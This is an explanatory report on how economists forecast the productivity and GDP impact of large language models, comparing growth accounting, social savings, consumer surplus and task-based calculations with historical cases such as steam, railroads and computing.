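# How economically valuable large language models could become, and what forecasts of their productivity impact rest on

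## What productivity forecasts measure

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. It can write, answer questions, program and, as an agent, carry out tasks with many steps. People use these models at work to draft and summarize documents, translate, write software, analyze data and answer customers, all of which *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists among the things AI can now do in part or in full. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) gathers studies that measure the effects of AI in customer service, professional writing, programming and management consulting, along with one study of job interviews conducted by an AI voice agent. Economists call it automation when AI does a task outright, and augmentation when AI helps a worker do the task faster or better.

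According to Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. (Growth that goes from 2 to 3 percent a year has risen by one percentage point.) The estimate in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is near the bottom of that range, and models of double-digit growth, such as the one in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, are at the top. Much of the spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises only because forecasters measure different quantities over different periods.

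### GDP, labor productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that an economy sells to final buyers over a year. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, equivalently defines it as the sum of value added across all industries. An industry's value added is the value of what it ships minus the value of the energy, materials and services it uses up in production.

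Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $1 million a year for access to a language model and charges households $10 million for wills and divorces. Together the two businesses contribute $10 million to GDP, not $11 million, because the law firm's charges already include the cost of the model. Spending of this kind raises GDP only if the firm produces more, whereas an investment such as a data center counts toward GDP as soon as a company builds it, before it has made anybody more productive. According to an IMF column (2026), GDP data therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution, while they miss productivity gains that spill over to the rest of the economy. A jump in GDP during a building boom is thus weak evidence about productivity.

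Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The headline US series covers only businesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes government, households and nonprofit institutions because statisticians estimate their output mainly from staff pay, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth. If a language model let a tax office handle twice as many returns with the same staff, the headline figure would not change.

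Output per hour can rise because people work in better ways, but also because they have more equipment. Economists separate the two with a method that Robert Solow published in 1957:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of labor)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. TFP, or total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that more capital and labor do not explain. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they subtract the other terms from output growth and call what remains TFP. It therefore includes better management and economies of scale as well as new technology. Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs would double output.

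*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives figures for a US economy without AI. GDP grows 2 percent a year. Workers receive 60 percent of income and the labor force grows 0.33 percent a year, so labor contributes about 0.2 percentage points of GDP growth (0.6 × 0.33). Capital receives 40 percent of income and grows 2 percent a year, so it contributes 0.8 points. The remaining 1.0 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

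Labor productivity in this economy grows 1.67 percent a year, which is the 2 percent growth of output minus the 0.33 percent growth of labor. TFP contributes 1 percentage point of that. The other 0.67 comes from capital deepening, which is growth in equipment, buildings and software per worker. Official statistics use capital per hour instead, and also include a small term for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

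The distinction matters for forecasts because a rise in TFP usually leads to capital deepening, as better methods make more equipment worth buying. If capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, the equation above simplifies to labor productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labor's share. With a share of 0.6, each point of TFP growth goes with about 1.7 points of labor productivity growth. Economists at the OECD gave one 2024 forecast in both forms. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) records it as 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth, a ratio of about one and a half.

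That ratio grows when AI replaces workers outright, because firms that move tasks from people to machines need more machines. Korinek and colleagues work through three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the middle one, AI leaves TFP 3.1 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and GDP 8.3 percent higher. The GDP gain is larger because the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, which adds about 5.5 points at a weight of 0.4, while somewhat higher unemployment subtracts a little.

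### A higher level or faster growth

Two countries that would each have grown 2 percent a year without AI could look the same after ten years even if AI affected their growth differently. In the first, AI raises output by 10 percent over ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. In the second, AI permanently raises growth to 3 percent. After ten years, both are about 10 percent richer than they would have been, and their output alone doesn't show which is which. After fifty years, the first is still 10 percent ahead of where it would have been without AI, while the second is 63 percent ahead.

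Economists call the first outcome a level effect and the second a growth effect. Even a small growth effect is worth a great deal to a government. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster than the baseline, US public debt relative to GDP would be about 40 percent lower by 2052.

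Arnon's forecast, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, is almost purely a level effect. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.18 points in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new tasks on which the tools pay for themselves. In 2035, TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher than they would have been without AI, and the gap grows to nearly 3 percent in 2055 and 3.7 percent in 2075. Growth stays a little under 0.04 points a year higher, but only because the industries that use AI most already have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. But Arnon leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, so the calculation was almost bound to show growth returning to roughly its old rate.

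In a 2023 essay that Cunningham summarizes, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek include innovation in their forecast. They suppose that AI makes information workers 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a level effect of 18 percent, which they spread over ten years. A second projection also adds one percentage point to annual growth, for the new ideas that more productive researchers would have. With baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year, output after twenty years is 59 percent above its starting point with the level effect alone and 93 percent with both. The extra percentage point is an assumption, and it accounts for more of the gain over the baseline than the level effect does.

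Much of this debate relies on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The usual examples are steam engines, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in OpenAI's model names.) Zeytoon-Nejad points out that most of the benefit from electricity came in the industries that bought it. Power companies' revenue would therefore have been a poor guide to its value. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, it won't necessarily have a growth effect. In Shenk's reading, the earlier ones produced large one-time jumps in living standards, after which growth rates settled down again.

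### Putting forecasts in the same units

The annual growth rate implied by a total change is output at the end divided by output at the start, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. For a gain of 7 percent over ten years, this is 1.07^(1/10) − 1, or 0.68 percent a year. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise over the same period takes 16.6 percent. Dividing the total percentage gain by the number of years is nearly accurate when the gain is small (7 divided by 10 is 0.7), but greatly overstates the annual rate when the gain is large. A tenfold rise is a gain of 900 percent, and dividing that by 15 gives 60 percent a year.

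Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* pairs that much-quoted forecast with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in productivity growth over ten years. Yet 7 percent over a decade is only 0.68 percent a year, less than half of 1.5. The two numbers measure different things. In the bank's full report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, the 1.5 points refer to US labor productivity and the 7 percent to world GDP. Even so, the figures don't match closely. The report also gives a worldwide productivity boost of 1.4 points a year, which compounds to 15 percent over a decade. It offers little to explain why GDP would rise by only half as much, beyond a remark that emerging economies would probably feel the effect later.

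The forecast's ten-year period begins when roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not today. If the gains took twenty years to arrive, the annual boost would be about half as large, and if they took thirty, about a third. This explains how Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* can estimate that AI will add 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034 and still repeat the estimate that widespread adoption would add 1.5 points to productivity growth.

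The table converts several forecasts to annual terms. The Acemoglu figure comes from the 2024 draft of his paper, and the European one from a 2025 study by IMF staff that Cunningham summarizes.

| Forecast | Figure as published | What it measures | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 draft | at most 0.71% in total | US TFP | 10 years | 0.07 |
| IMF staff | about 1% in total | productivity in Europe | 5 years | 0.2 |
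| Arnon | 1.5% in total | US TFP and GDP | 10 years | 0.15 |
| Arnon | 3.7% in total | US TFP and GDP | 50 years | 0.07 |
| OECD economists | 0.25–0.6 points a year | US TFP | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 7% in total | world GDP | 10 years | 0.68 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 points a year | US labor productivity | 10 years from wide adoption | 1.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 8.3% in total | US GDP | about 4 years | about 2 |

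Annual averages can also mislead, because they hide the size of the total effect and how it changes over time. Arnon's fifty-year total is five times as large as Acemoglu's ten-year total, but both average 0.07 points a year. In the scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the effect averages 2 points a year but rises steeply. By the last year, GDP is growing 5.4 percent, 3.4 points faster than without AI.

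Even careful writers compare forecasts in different units. Shenk compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with one of Korinek's scenarios, in which GDP grows 18 percent a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, so the annual gap is about 250-fold, and even that compares TFP with GDP. Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts in a single column for annual excess growth, meaning growth above what would have happened anyway, but the column mixes TFP, labor productivity and GDP figures. The entry for a Bank for International Settlements study is 2.5 percent, though the study assumes that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. Its model turns this into GDP almost 30 percent higher after a decade.

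The same column lists 18 percent from Korinek and 30 percent from Epoch AI, which are total growth rates rather than AI's addition to growth. Comparing them with the additions requires subtracting the growth that forecasters expect without AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and other groups, puts the typical US baseline from government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. With a 2.0 percent baseline, AI adds 2.7 points to annual growth if the economy doubles in 15 years and 14.6 points if it grows tenfold in that time.

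## How the economic value of an invention is measured

Whether an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year from AI would be large depends on how much earlier inventions added. Economists have measured the value of inventions in four ways: their contribution to productivity growth, the social saving they bring, the consumer surplus they create, and the revenue or market value of the companies that sell them. The same invention can appear several times more valuable by one measure than by another.

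### Contribution to productivity growth

Solow's method, known as growth accounting, can also estimate one technology's contribution to growth by adding two parts. The first is growth in the technology's equipment (such as steam engines or computers) per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that this equipment earns. The second is TFP growth in the industry that supplies the equipment or the power, multiplied by the size of that industry relative to GDP.

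Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam power contributed to British economic growth. One horsepower of steam cost a textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. British industry had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so cheaper power saved it about £37.7 million that year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The growing number of engines per worker added another 0.09 points and railways added 0.07, for a total of 0.21. Steam's contribution was 0.01 points a year between 1760 and 1800, when James Watt was improving the engine, and peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870.

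For computing, Crafts uses estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who found that computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, 0.87 points from 1991 to 1995, and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. Computing was therefore already adding more each year than steam ever had when Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The totals are closer than the annual rates, with steam's contributions compounding to about 22 percent over the eighty years from 1830 to 1910 and computing's to about 30 percent over twenty-eight years.

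Estimates for electricity are rougher. In a 2024 paper that Cunningham summarizes, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that the electricity wave raised Europe's annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and that the digital wave raised US growth by 0.8 points in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They use whole waves of productivity growth as benchmarks for AI, rather than adding up the contribution of electrical equipment. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) re-estimated US TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. They rejected both the claim that four great inventions produced most of it and the claim that spillovers from electricity drove it indirectly, so 1.3 points is better treated as a high estimate of electricity's effect.

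Growth accounting measures how much growth came through a technology, but not how much slower growth would have been without it. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment and gained something from that. The method also leaves out spillovers, such as the better factory layouts that electric motors made possible, unless someone estimates them separately. It also measures the value of new products poorly. Crafts (2003), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*, cites an estimate that mobile phones were worth $111 billion to American consumers in 1999, a gain that ordinary price indexes miss.

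### Social saving

The social saving of an invention is the extra cost society would bear if it had to do the same things with the next best alternative. In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) gives the example of a million people who each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, which is a social saving of $2 million.

Robert Fogel developed the method in the 1960s to test the common belief that American growth had depended on railroads. He estimated what it would have cost to ship the goods that railroads carried in 1890 between the same places without trains. If wagons had been the only alternative, the cost would have been more than a third of national income. But the United States also had rivers and canals, and with those available, the saving from railroads on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1 percent of national income. Fogel also used topographical maps to plan 37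 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth digging without railroads. Extending the calculation to all freight gave a saving of at most 4.7 percent of gross national product, a measure close to GDP. Fogel concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

Other historians have disputed the number. Albert Fishlow, who made his own estimates for 1859, maintained that the true figure for 1890 was at least 10 percent. A later estimate that counts the time travelers saved adds 2.6 percent for passenger travel, which Fogel left out.

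Fogel meant the social saving to be an upper limit, because the method assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. This overstates the gain only modestly when the old and new prices are close. Fogel estimated that a more realistic response to price would lower the saving on farm goods by 28 percent. The overstatement is much larger when the price falls steeply, as it can when a language model takes over a task. Suppose that translating a document used to cost $100 and now costs $1, and that people have a million documents translated a year. The social saving is $99 million. But if people spend the same total on translation whatever the price, they bought only 10,000 translations at $100. The true gain to users is then about $4.6 million, because most of the other 990,000 documents are ones that nobody would have paid much to translate. For any product with this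 kind of demand, Leunig's formula puts the gain to users at 69 percent of the social saving when the price halves and 26 percent when it falls to a tenth.

The method can also understate an invention's value, because it counts only what users save on the service itself. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport also let other businesses grow and cut their own costs. He suggested this might make the full benefit ten times as large, but did not provide examples. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897. A business of that size needed fast, reliable delivery that canals could not offer.

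Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measured a related effect. Using county-level census data on manufacturing, they found that factories' costs averaged about 80 percent of their revenue. Borrowing limits, market power and other obstacles were keeping factories smaller than they should have been, so an expansion added more to the value of output than it cost. Railroads gave factories access to more customers, workers and materials, and factories expanded. Without railroads, and with the same US population, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower through this effect alone. Adding 2.7 percent for direct transport costs gives a total of 8.2 percent. The 2.7 percent comes from Fogel's work and is a narrower figure than the 4.7 percent for all freight. An earlier study by Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck had estimated a loss of 3.2 percent from the fall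 in land values, assuming that markets worked efficiently.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also report a larger loss of 27 percent. This estimate assumes that without railroads fewer immigrants would have come, so that the remaining workers would have been as well off as they actually were. The 27 percent therefore describes a smaller economy with fewer people, not a 27 percent loss for each American.

Social saving usually comes out smaller than a growth-accounting estimate. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, explains that it corresponds to the TFP part of growth accounting and omits the part that comes from more equipment, on the grounds that the money invested in railroads would have earned a normal return somewhere else. For US computing and telecommunications, growth accounting gives 1.29 points a year from 1995 to 2000, while a social-saving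 study by Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker gives 0.59 points a year from 1992 to 1999. (Leunig points out that Bayoumi and Haacker really calculated the change in consumer surplus.)

The gap between growth accounting and social saving estimates is far wider in countries that export the technology. In Ireland in the late 1990s, the technology added 3.82 points a year to growth by growth accounting, but its social saving was only 0.39 points. Ireland made a great deal of computer equipment and sold most of it abroad, so the falling prices benefited foreign buyers. Australia made very little but gained more from using it than Ireland did. A country that builds no language models could likewise gain as much from them as one that does.

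### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the most users would pay for something minus what they do pay. Economists generally regard it as the best measure of how much better off an invention makes its users, and it suits products that people use for free. However, it is difficult to find out what people would pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month for a sum of money. Each person was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the answers to draw a curve showing the share of users who would refuse each amount. The area under the curve gives the average value, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. The same method gave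 $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen presents the latest update in *What is generative AI worth?*, with a total of $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

The valuations behind the average are very uneven. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500 and are counted at exactly that amount. That 12 percent accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × 500), so nearly half of the total depends on a small group whose real valuation the survey did not measure. The total is too high if some of them would refuse any offer out of stubbornness or because no money was really at stake, and too low if they are programmers who earn thousands of dollars a month more with AI.

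The question also measures the loss of something people already have, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this is the right measure for a tool already in use. They add that losing AI for a year might harm users more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

The $183 billion surplus is roughly 0.6 percent of the US economy of about $31 trillion. Most of this benefit never passes through a market, so the figure doesn't mean that AI has raised GDP by 0.6 percent. Nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI for work, so part of what they value may be extra output or earnings that GDP already counts. A forecaster who simply added the surplus to a productivity gain could therefore count some of the benefit twice.

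### Revenue and market value

A company's revenue is easy to observe, but it differs from the value of what the company sells. It leaves out consumer surplus, and it includes the cost of chips, electricity and staff that could have produced something else. Revenue can rise because a product has become more useful or because the seller has started charging for it.

In remarks on an earlier estimate, Collis put US consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 at $97 billion, against about $7 billion of US revenue for the companies that sell it, so users received about 93 percent of the combined total. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion with the research firm Gartner's forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The ratio is 12 to 1, but revenue keeps changing and the $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses. *Artificial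 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that revenue has grown rapidly and that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but it finds only small effects on nationwide productivity so far.

An invention's revenue is normally small relative to its benefits. William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation US companies kept as profit above a normal return on their investment between 1948 and 2001. According to NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), innovators captured about 7 percent of the gain in the first year, and competitors then eroded their extra profits by about 20 percent a year. Over the life of an innovation, its makers kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain. Railroad companies kept a larger share. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate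 that US railroads captured 7 percent of the social return on their investment, and an older study implies about a third for British railroads.

These percentages can't be used to convert revenue into social value, because Nordhaus measured extra profits, and a company can have high revenue without any. The 2.2 percent is also an average over different industries. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more of the value they create, and weather forecasters keep almost none. How much the makers of language models will keep depends on how easily customers can switch to a rival.

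Market value is even harder to interpret, because it reflects what investors expect sellers to earn in future. Nordhaus cited as a warning the late 1990s, when the shares of computer, software and telecommunications companies gained about $6 trillion in value. That gain would have been justified if the companies could keep 90 percent of the benefits of their innovations. The share that innovators had historically kept justified a gain of about $400 billion.

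A market value is also a lump sum, whereas the other yardsticks usually give an amount per year. To compare them, economists convert an annual gain into a present value, the sum that would be worth as much today as the whole stream of future gains. If a gain grows at a steady rate, its present value is the first year's gain divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. In an economy of $31 trillion, a lasting 1 percent gain is $310 billion a year. If it grows 2 percent a year with the economy and the discount rate is 5 percent, its present value is

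$310 billion ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) ≈ $10.3 trillion.

The result is sensitive to the discount rate. A rate of 4 percent gives $15.5 trillion, and 7 percent gives $6.2 trillion. At 5 percent, a ten-year delay in the gain lowers its value from $10.3 trillion to $7.7 trillion. If the inventors keep 2.2 percent of the value, as Nordhaus estimated, only about $230 billion of the $10.3 trillion goes to their shareholders, so an invention worth trillions to a country can still disappoint its investors.

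### Past inventions side by side

The table lists the main estimates. Percentages of GDP or GNP show how much the invention raised the level of output, or the equivalent in benefits. Points a year show how much it added to annual growth.

| Invention | What the estimate measures | Size | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, US, 1890 | social saving on freight | at most 4.7% of GNP | Fogel |
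| Railroads, US, 1890 | loss of land value without them | 3.2% | Donaldson and Hornbeck |
| Railroads, US, 1890 | productivity loss without them, same population | 8.2% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
| Railroads, US, 1890 | productivity loss without them, smaller population | 27% | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | growth accounting | 0.38 points a year | Crafts |
| Electricity, Europe, 1920s | productivity wave | 1.3 points a year | Aghion and Bunel |
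| Computing and telecoms, US, 1974–1990 | growth accounting | 0.68 points a year | Oliner and Sichel |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1996–2001 | growth accounting | 1.79 points a year | Oliner and Sichel |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1985–2001 | social saving | 5.6% of GDP | Bayoumi and Haacker |
| Generative AI, US, July 2026 | consumer surplus | $183 billion a year, about 0.6% of GDP | Nguyen |

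Using this table to rank railroads against computing would be misleading. The 27 percent figure for railroads measures something different from the 5.6 percent for computing. The 4.7 percent figure for railroads is an upper limit, while the 5.6 percent is an estimate that allows for demand. Even with a single measure, the ranking would depend on what the economist assumes people would have used instead, and on how much credit goes to other inventions.

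### What people would have used instead

Railways were worth far more in Mexico than in the United States. John Coatsworth's mid-range estimate of the social saving on freight was 31.5 percent of Mexican GNP in 1910. In Argentina, the saving was 26 percent in 1913. The difference from the United States came from the alternatives to rail rather than the quality of the trains. Railways saved more in countries that relied on roads than in those where good canals or coastal shipping already made transport cheap. Steam engines in Britain also had a good alternative, since water wheels still supplied as much power as steam in 1830.

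The alternative to an invention is also a guess, because people would have improved it if the invention had not existed. By 1890 engineers had long since stopped improving canals, so nobody knows how cheap water transport might have become. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025) tests one such improvement by adding Fogel's extra canals. The estimated loss from having no railroads is 27 percent of GDP without the extra canals and 24 percent with them. The canals therefore make little difference to that estimate, although the choice between canals and wagons made a large difference to Fogel's.

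Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed people on the value of having access to any AI tools at all, rather than only search engines, other software and each other. Losing only ChatGPT would matter much less if Gemini or Claude could do the same work. The results suggest that they could, since valuations did not differ significantly between users of different tools, and people who used several did not value AI significantly more. Language models as a whole could therefore rank among the most valuable inventions even if no single company's model were worth much more than its nearest rival. Estimates that compare language models with the technology of 2020 also need to account for the better search and translation software that companies would have built without them.

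### Dividing the credit

Many inventions are useful only in combination. Suppose that a language model and a new kind of chip together bring in $100 billion a year, and that neither is worth anything without the other. By the test that Fogel applied to railroads, each is worth $100 billion a year, because removing either one would lose the full amount. Yet the two together are also worth only $100 billion a year. The values of many such inventions, measured this way, could therefore add up to more than all of economic growth.

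The historical estimates contain overlaps of this kind. Crafts credits steam with 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, of which 0.26 came from railways and 0.12 from stationary engines. Anyone who lists steam and railways as separate inventions has to decide which to credit with the 0.26. By contrast, steam should not get credit for the mechanized cotton mill, because inventors developed all the major advances in textile production for other sources of power.

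Growth accounting avoids double counting by crediting each kind of equipment in proportion to the income it earns. This keeps the total right, but income is a poor guide to how much the economy would lose without a particular kind of equipment. A cheap component that everything else depends on gets very little credit. The question of how to divide credit also arises when a company spends $1 million on a language model and $5 million on reorganizing its work around it. A forecaster who assigns the whole gain to the model will value it much more highly than one who treats the reorganization as a separate investment with its own return.

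## The calculation behind most forecasts

Most forecasters estimate what share of the economy's work AI will do and how much cheaper it will make that work, then multiply the two. They have to estimate because they have no records of future language models, whereas Crafts could calculate what steam added to British growth from records of how many engines there were and what their power cost.

Most forecasts treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to a paper by Korinek and colleagues, gives the example of a nurse who sees patients on the ward, draws blood, records vital signs and orders supplies. AI might record the vital signs by itself or help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients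 to treat first.

### Hulten's theorem

The step from single tasks to the whole economy relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to tasks, it is

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × percentage fall in its cost).

Suppose reviewing contracts accounts for 0.5 percent of GDP, and AI makes each review 20 percent cheaper. The same reviewing now takes fewer people and less equipment, saving 0.1 percent of GDP (0.5 × 0.20). The freed people and equipment can produce something else, so TFP rises by about 0.1 percent.

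In practice, much else would change too. Clients would order more reviews, some lawyers would move to other work, and some firms would grow at the expense of others. Hulten's theorem lets a forecaster ignore all this as long as the savings are small and the economy is efficient. In an efficient economy, the last dollar spent on contract review produces as much value as the last dollar spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars from one to the other gains almost nothing. It also makes no difference to TFP whether AI automates a task or augments the worker, because only the fall in cost counts. (The approximation gets worse as the savings get larger, which matters most for forecasts of very fast growth.)

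Nobody has cost data for every task in the economy, so forecasters replace the long sum with a product of four averages:

TFP gain ≈ exposure × adoption share × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs.

Exposure is the share of tasks, weighted by pay or value, that a language model could do or speed up substantially. The adoption share is the fraction of that exposed work that people do with AI. The labor cost saving is the average saving on that work. The last term, labor's share of costs, is included because AI saves labor, but firms still have to pay for buildings and equipment. Doubling any of the four terms doubles the forecast, and a forecaster who is somewhat optimistic about all of them ends up with a very optimistic total.

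### Three forecasts worked through

Acemoglu sets exposure at 20 percent and assumes that firms will find AI worth using on 23 percent of the exposed work within ten years. AI therefore affects 4.6 percent of all tasks. It saves 27 percent of labor costs on those tasks, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of value added once industries are weighted by their exposure. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

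or 0.66 percent over ten years. The 2024 draft had a labor share of 57 percent, and that one change explains why its total was 0.71 percent.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula but put exposure at 60 percent, the adoption share at 50 percent, the labor cost saving at 40 percent and labor's share at 57 percent:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent over ten years. This is their central estimate. Taking the lowest value they consider plausible for every input gives 0.07 percentage points a year, and taking the highest gives 1.24.

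Korinek and colleagues state the saving as a log gain, a proportional change in natural logarithms. A log gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more output per hour, or 36 percent less time per task. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030, people use it 40 percent of the times they do those tasks, and the log gain is 0.45. With labor receiving 60 percent of income, the TFP gain is

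0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. Solving the model exactly gives 0.029, so the approximation still works well at this size. A small boost from extra research brings the published figure to 3.1 percent.

AI does 12 percent of all tasks in this scenario (0.30 × 0.40), compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's forecast and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for comparing the three papers, spreads the 3.1 percent over the six years from 2024 and gets 0.51 points a year. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. To reach 12 percent by the end of those six years, AI's share of the economy's work would have to grow almost ninefold in three and a half years.

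### Why the first two forecasts differ tenfold

The table compares Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's. The ratios between them multiply to about 10, so the last column uses logarithms to show each input's share of the gap.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Adoption share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
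| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap. Changing exposure alone would raise Acemoglu's total from 0.66 to 2.0 percent, and changing the adoption share as well would raise the total to 4.3 percent.

The disagreement over exposure is mostly about definitions. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. The 60 percent comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and assume that the two are similar. Combining it with a 40 percent saving is also a problem, because a broad definition of exposure includes many tasks on which AI helps only a little, while the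 40 percent comes from experiments in programming, writing and customer service, where AI helps a lot. A forecaster who chooses the broad definition should probably assume a smaller average saving.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on adoption. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how much of the work would be worth automating at the prices of the time. Keeping it fixed for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. In the same study, the share rises to about 50 percent after a decade if costs fall 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel chose 22 percent because computing costs had recently been falling at about that rate.

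The estimates of labor cost savings differ because they use different experiments. Acemoglu averages gains of 40 percent in professional writing and 14 percent in customer service. Aghion and Bunel add a programming experiment with a gain of 56 percent, and for customer service they use the 25 percent that workers reached after a few months. They also treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in labor costs. If a 40 percent gain means 40 percent more output per hour, the labor cost of each unit falls by only 29 percent (1 − 1/1.4), and their total drops from 6.8 to 4.9 percent.

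In other comparisons, the time saved matters most. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with one of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year that Anthropic derived from how people use its model Claude. The two estimates assume similar exposure and differ mainly in the speedup. Conversations with Claude suggest a log gain of 1.6, which would make people five times as productive on the tasks involved. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with a log gain about a quarter as large, in line with field trials.

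### From TFP to GDP

In the middle Anthropic scenario, GDP rises by much more than TFP because the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43.9 percent over the period, and averages 42 percent, while higher unemployment means that about 0.8 percent fewer people are working. Converting the percentages to logs gives

0.031 (TFP) + 0.42 × 0.129 (capital) − 0.58 × 0.008 (labor) = 0.080,

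which is a GDP gain of 8.3 percent.

The capital stock grows this much because three quarters of AI use in the scenario is automation. AI takes over 9 percent of the tasks that workers used to do (0.12 × 0.75). One new task for people appears for every four that AI automates, so the net loss is 6.75 percent. Wages for those tasks came to about 4 percent of GDP. That income now goes to the owners of computers and software, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, and the higher return then attracts investment.

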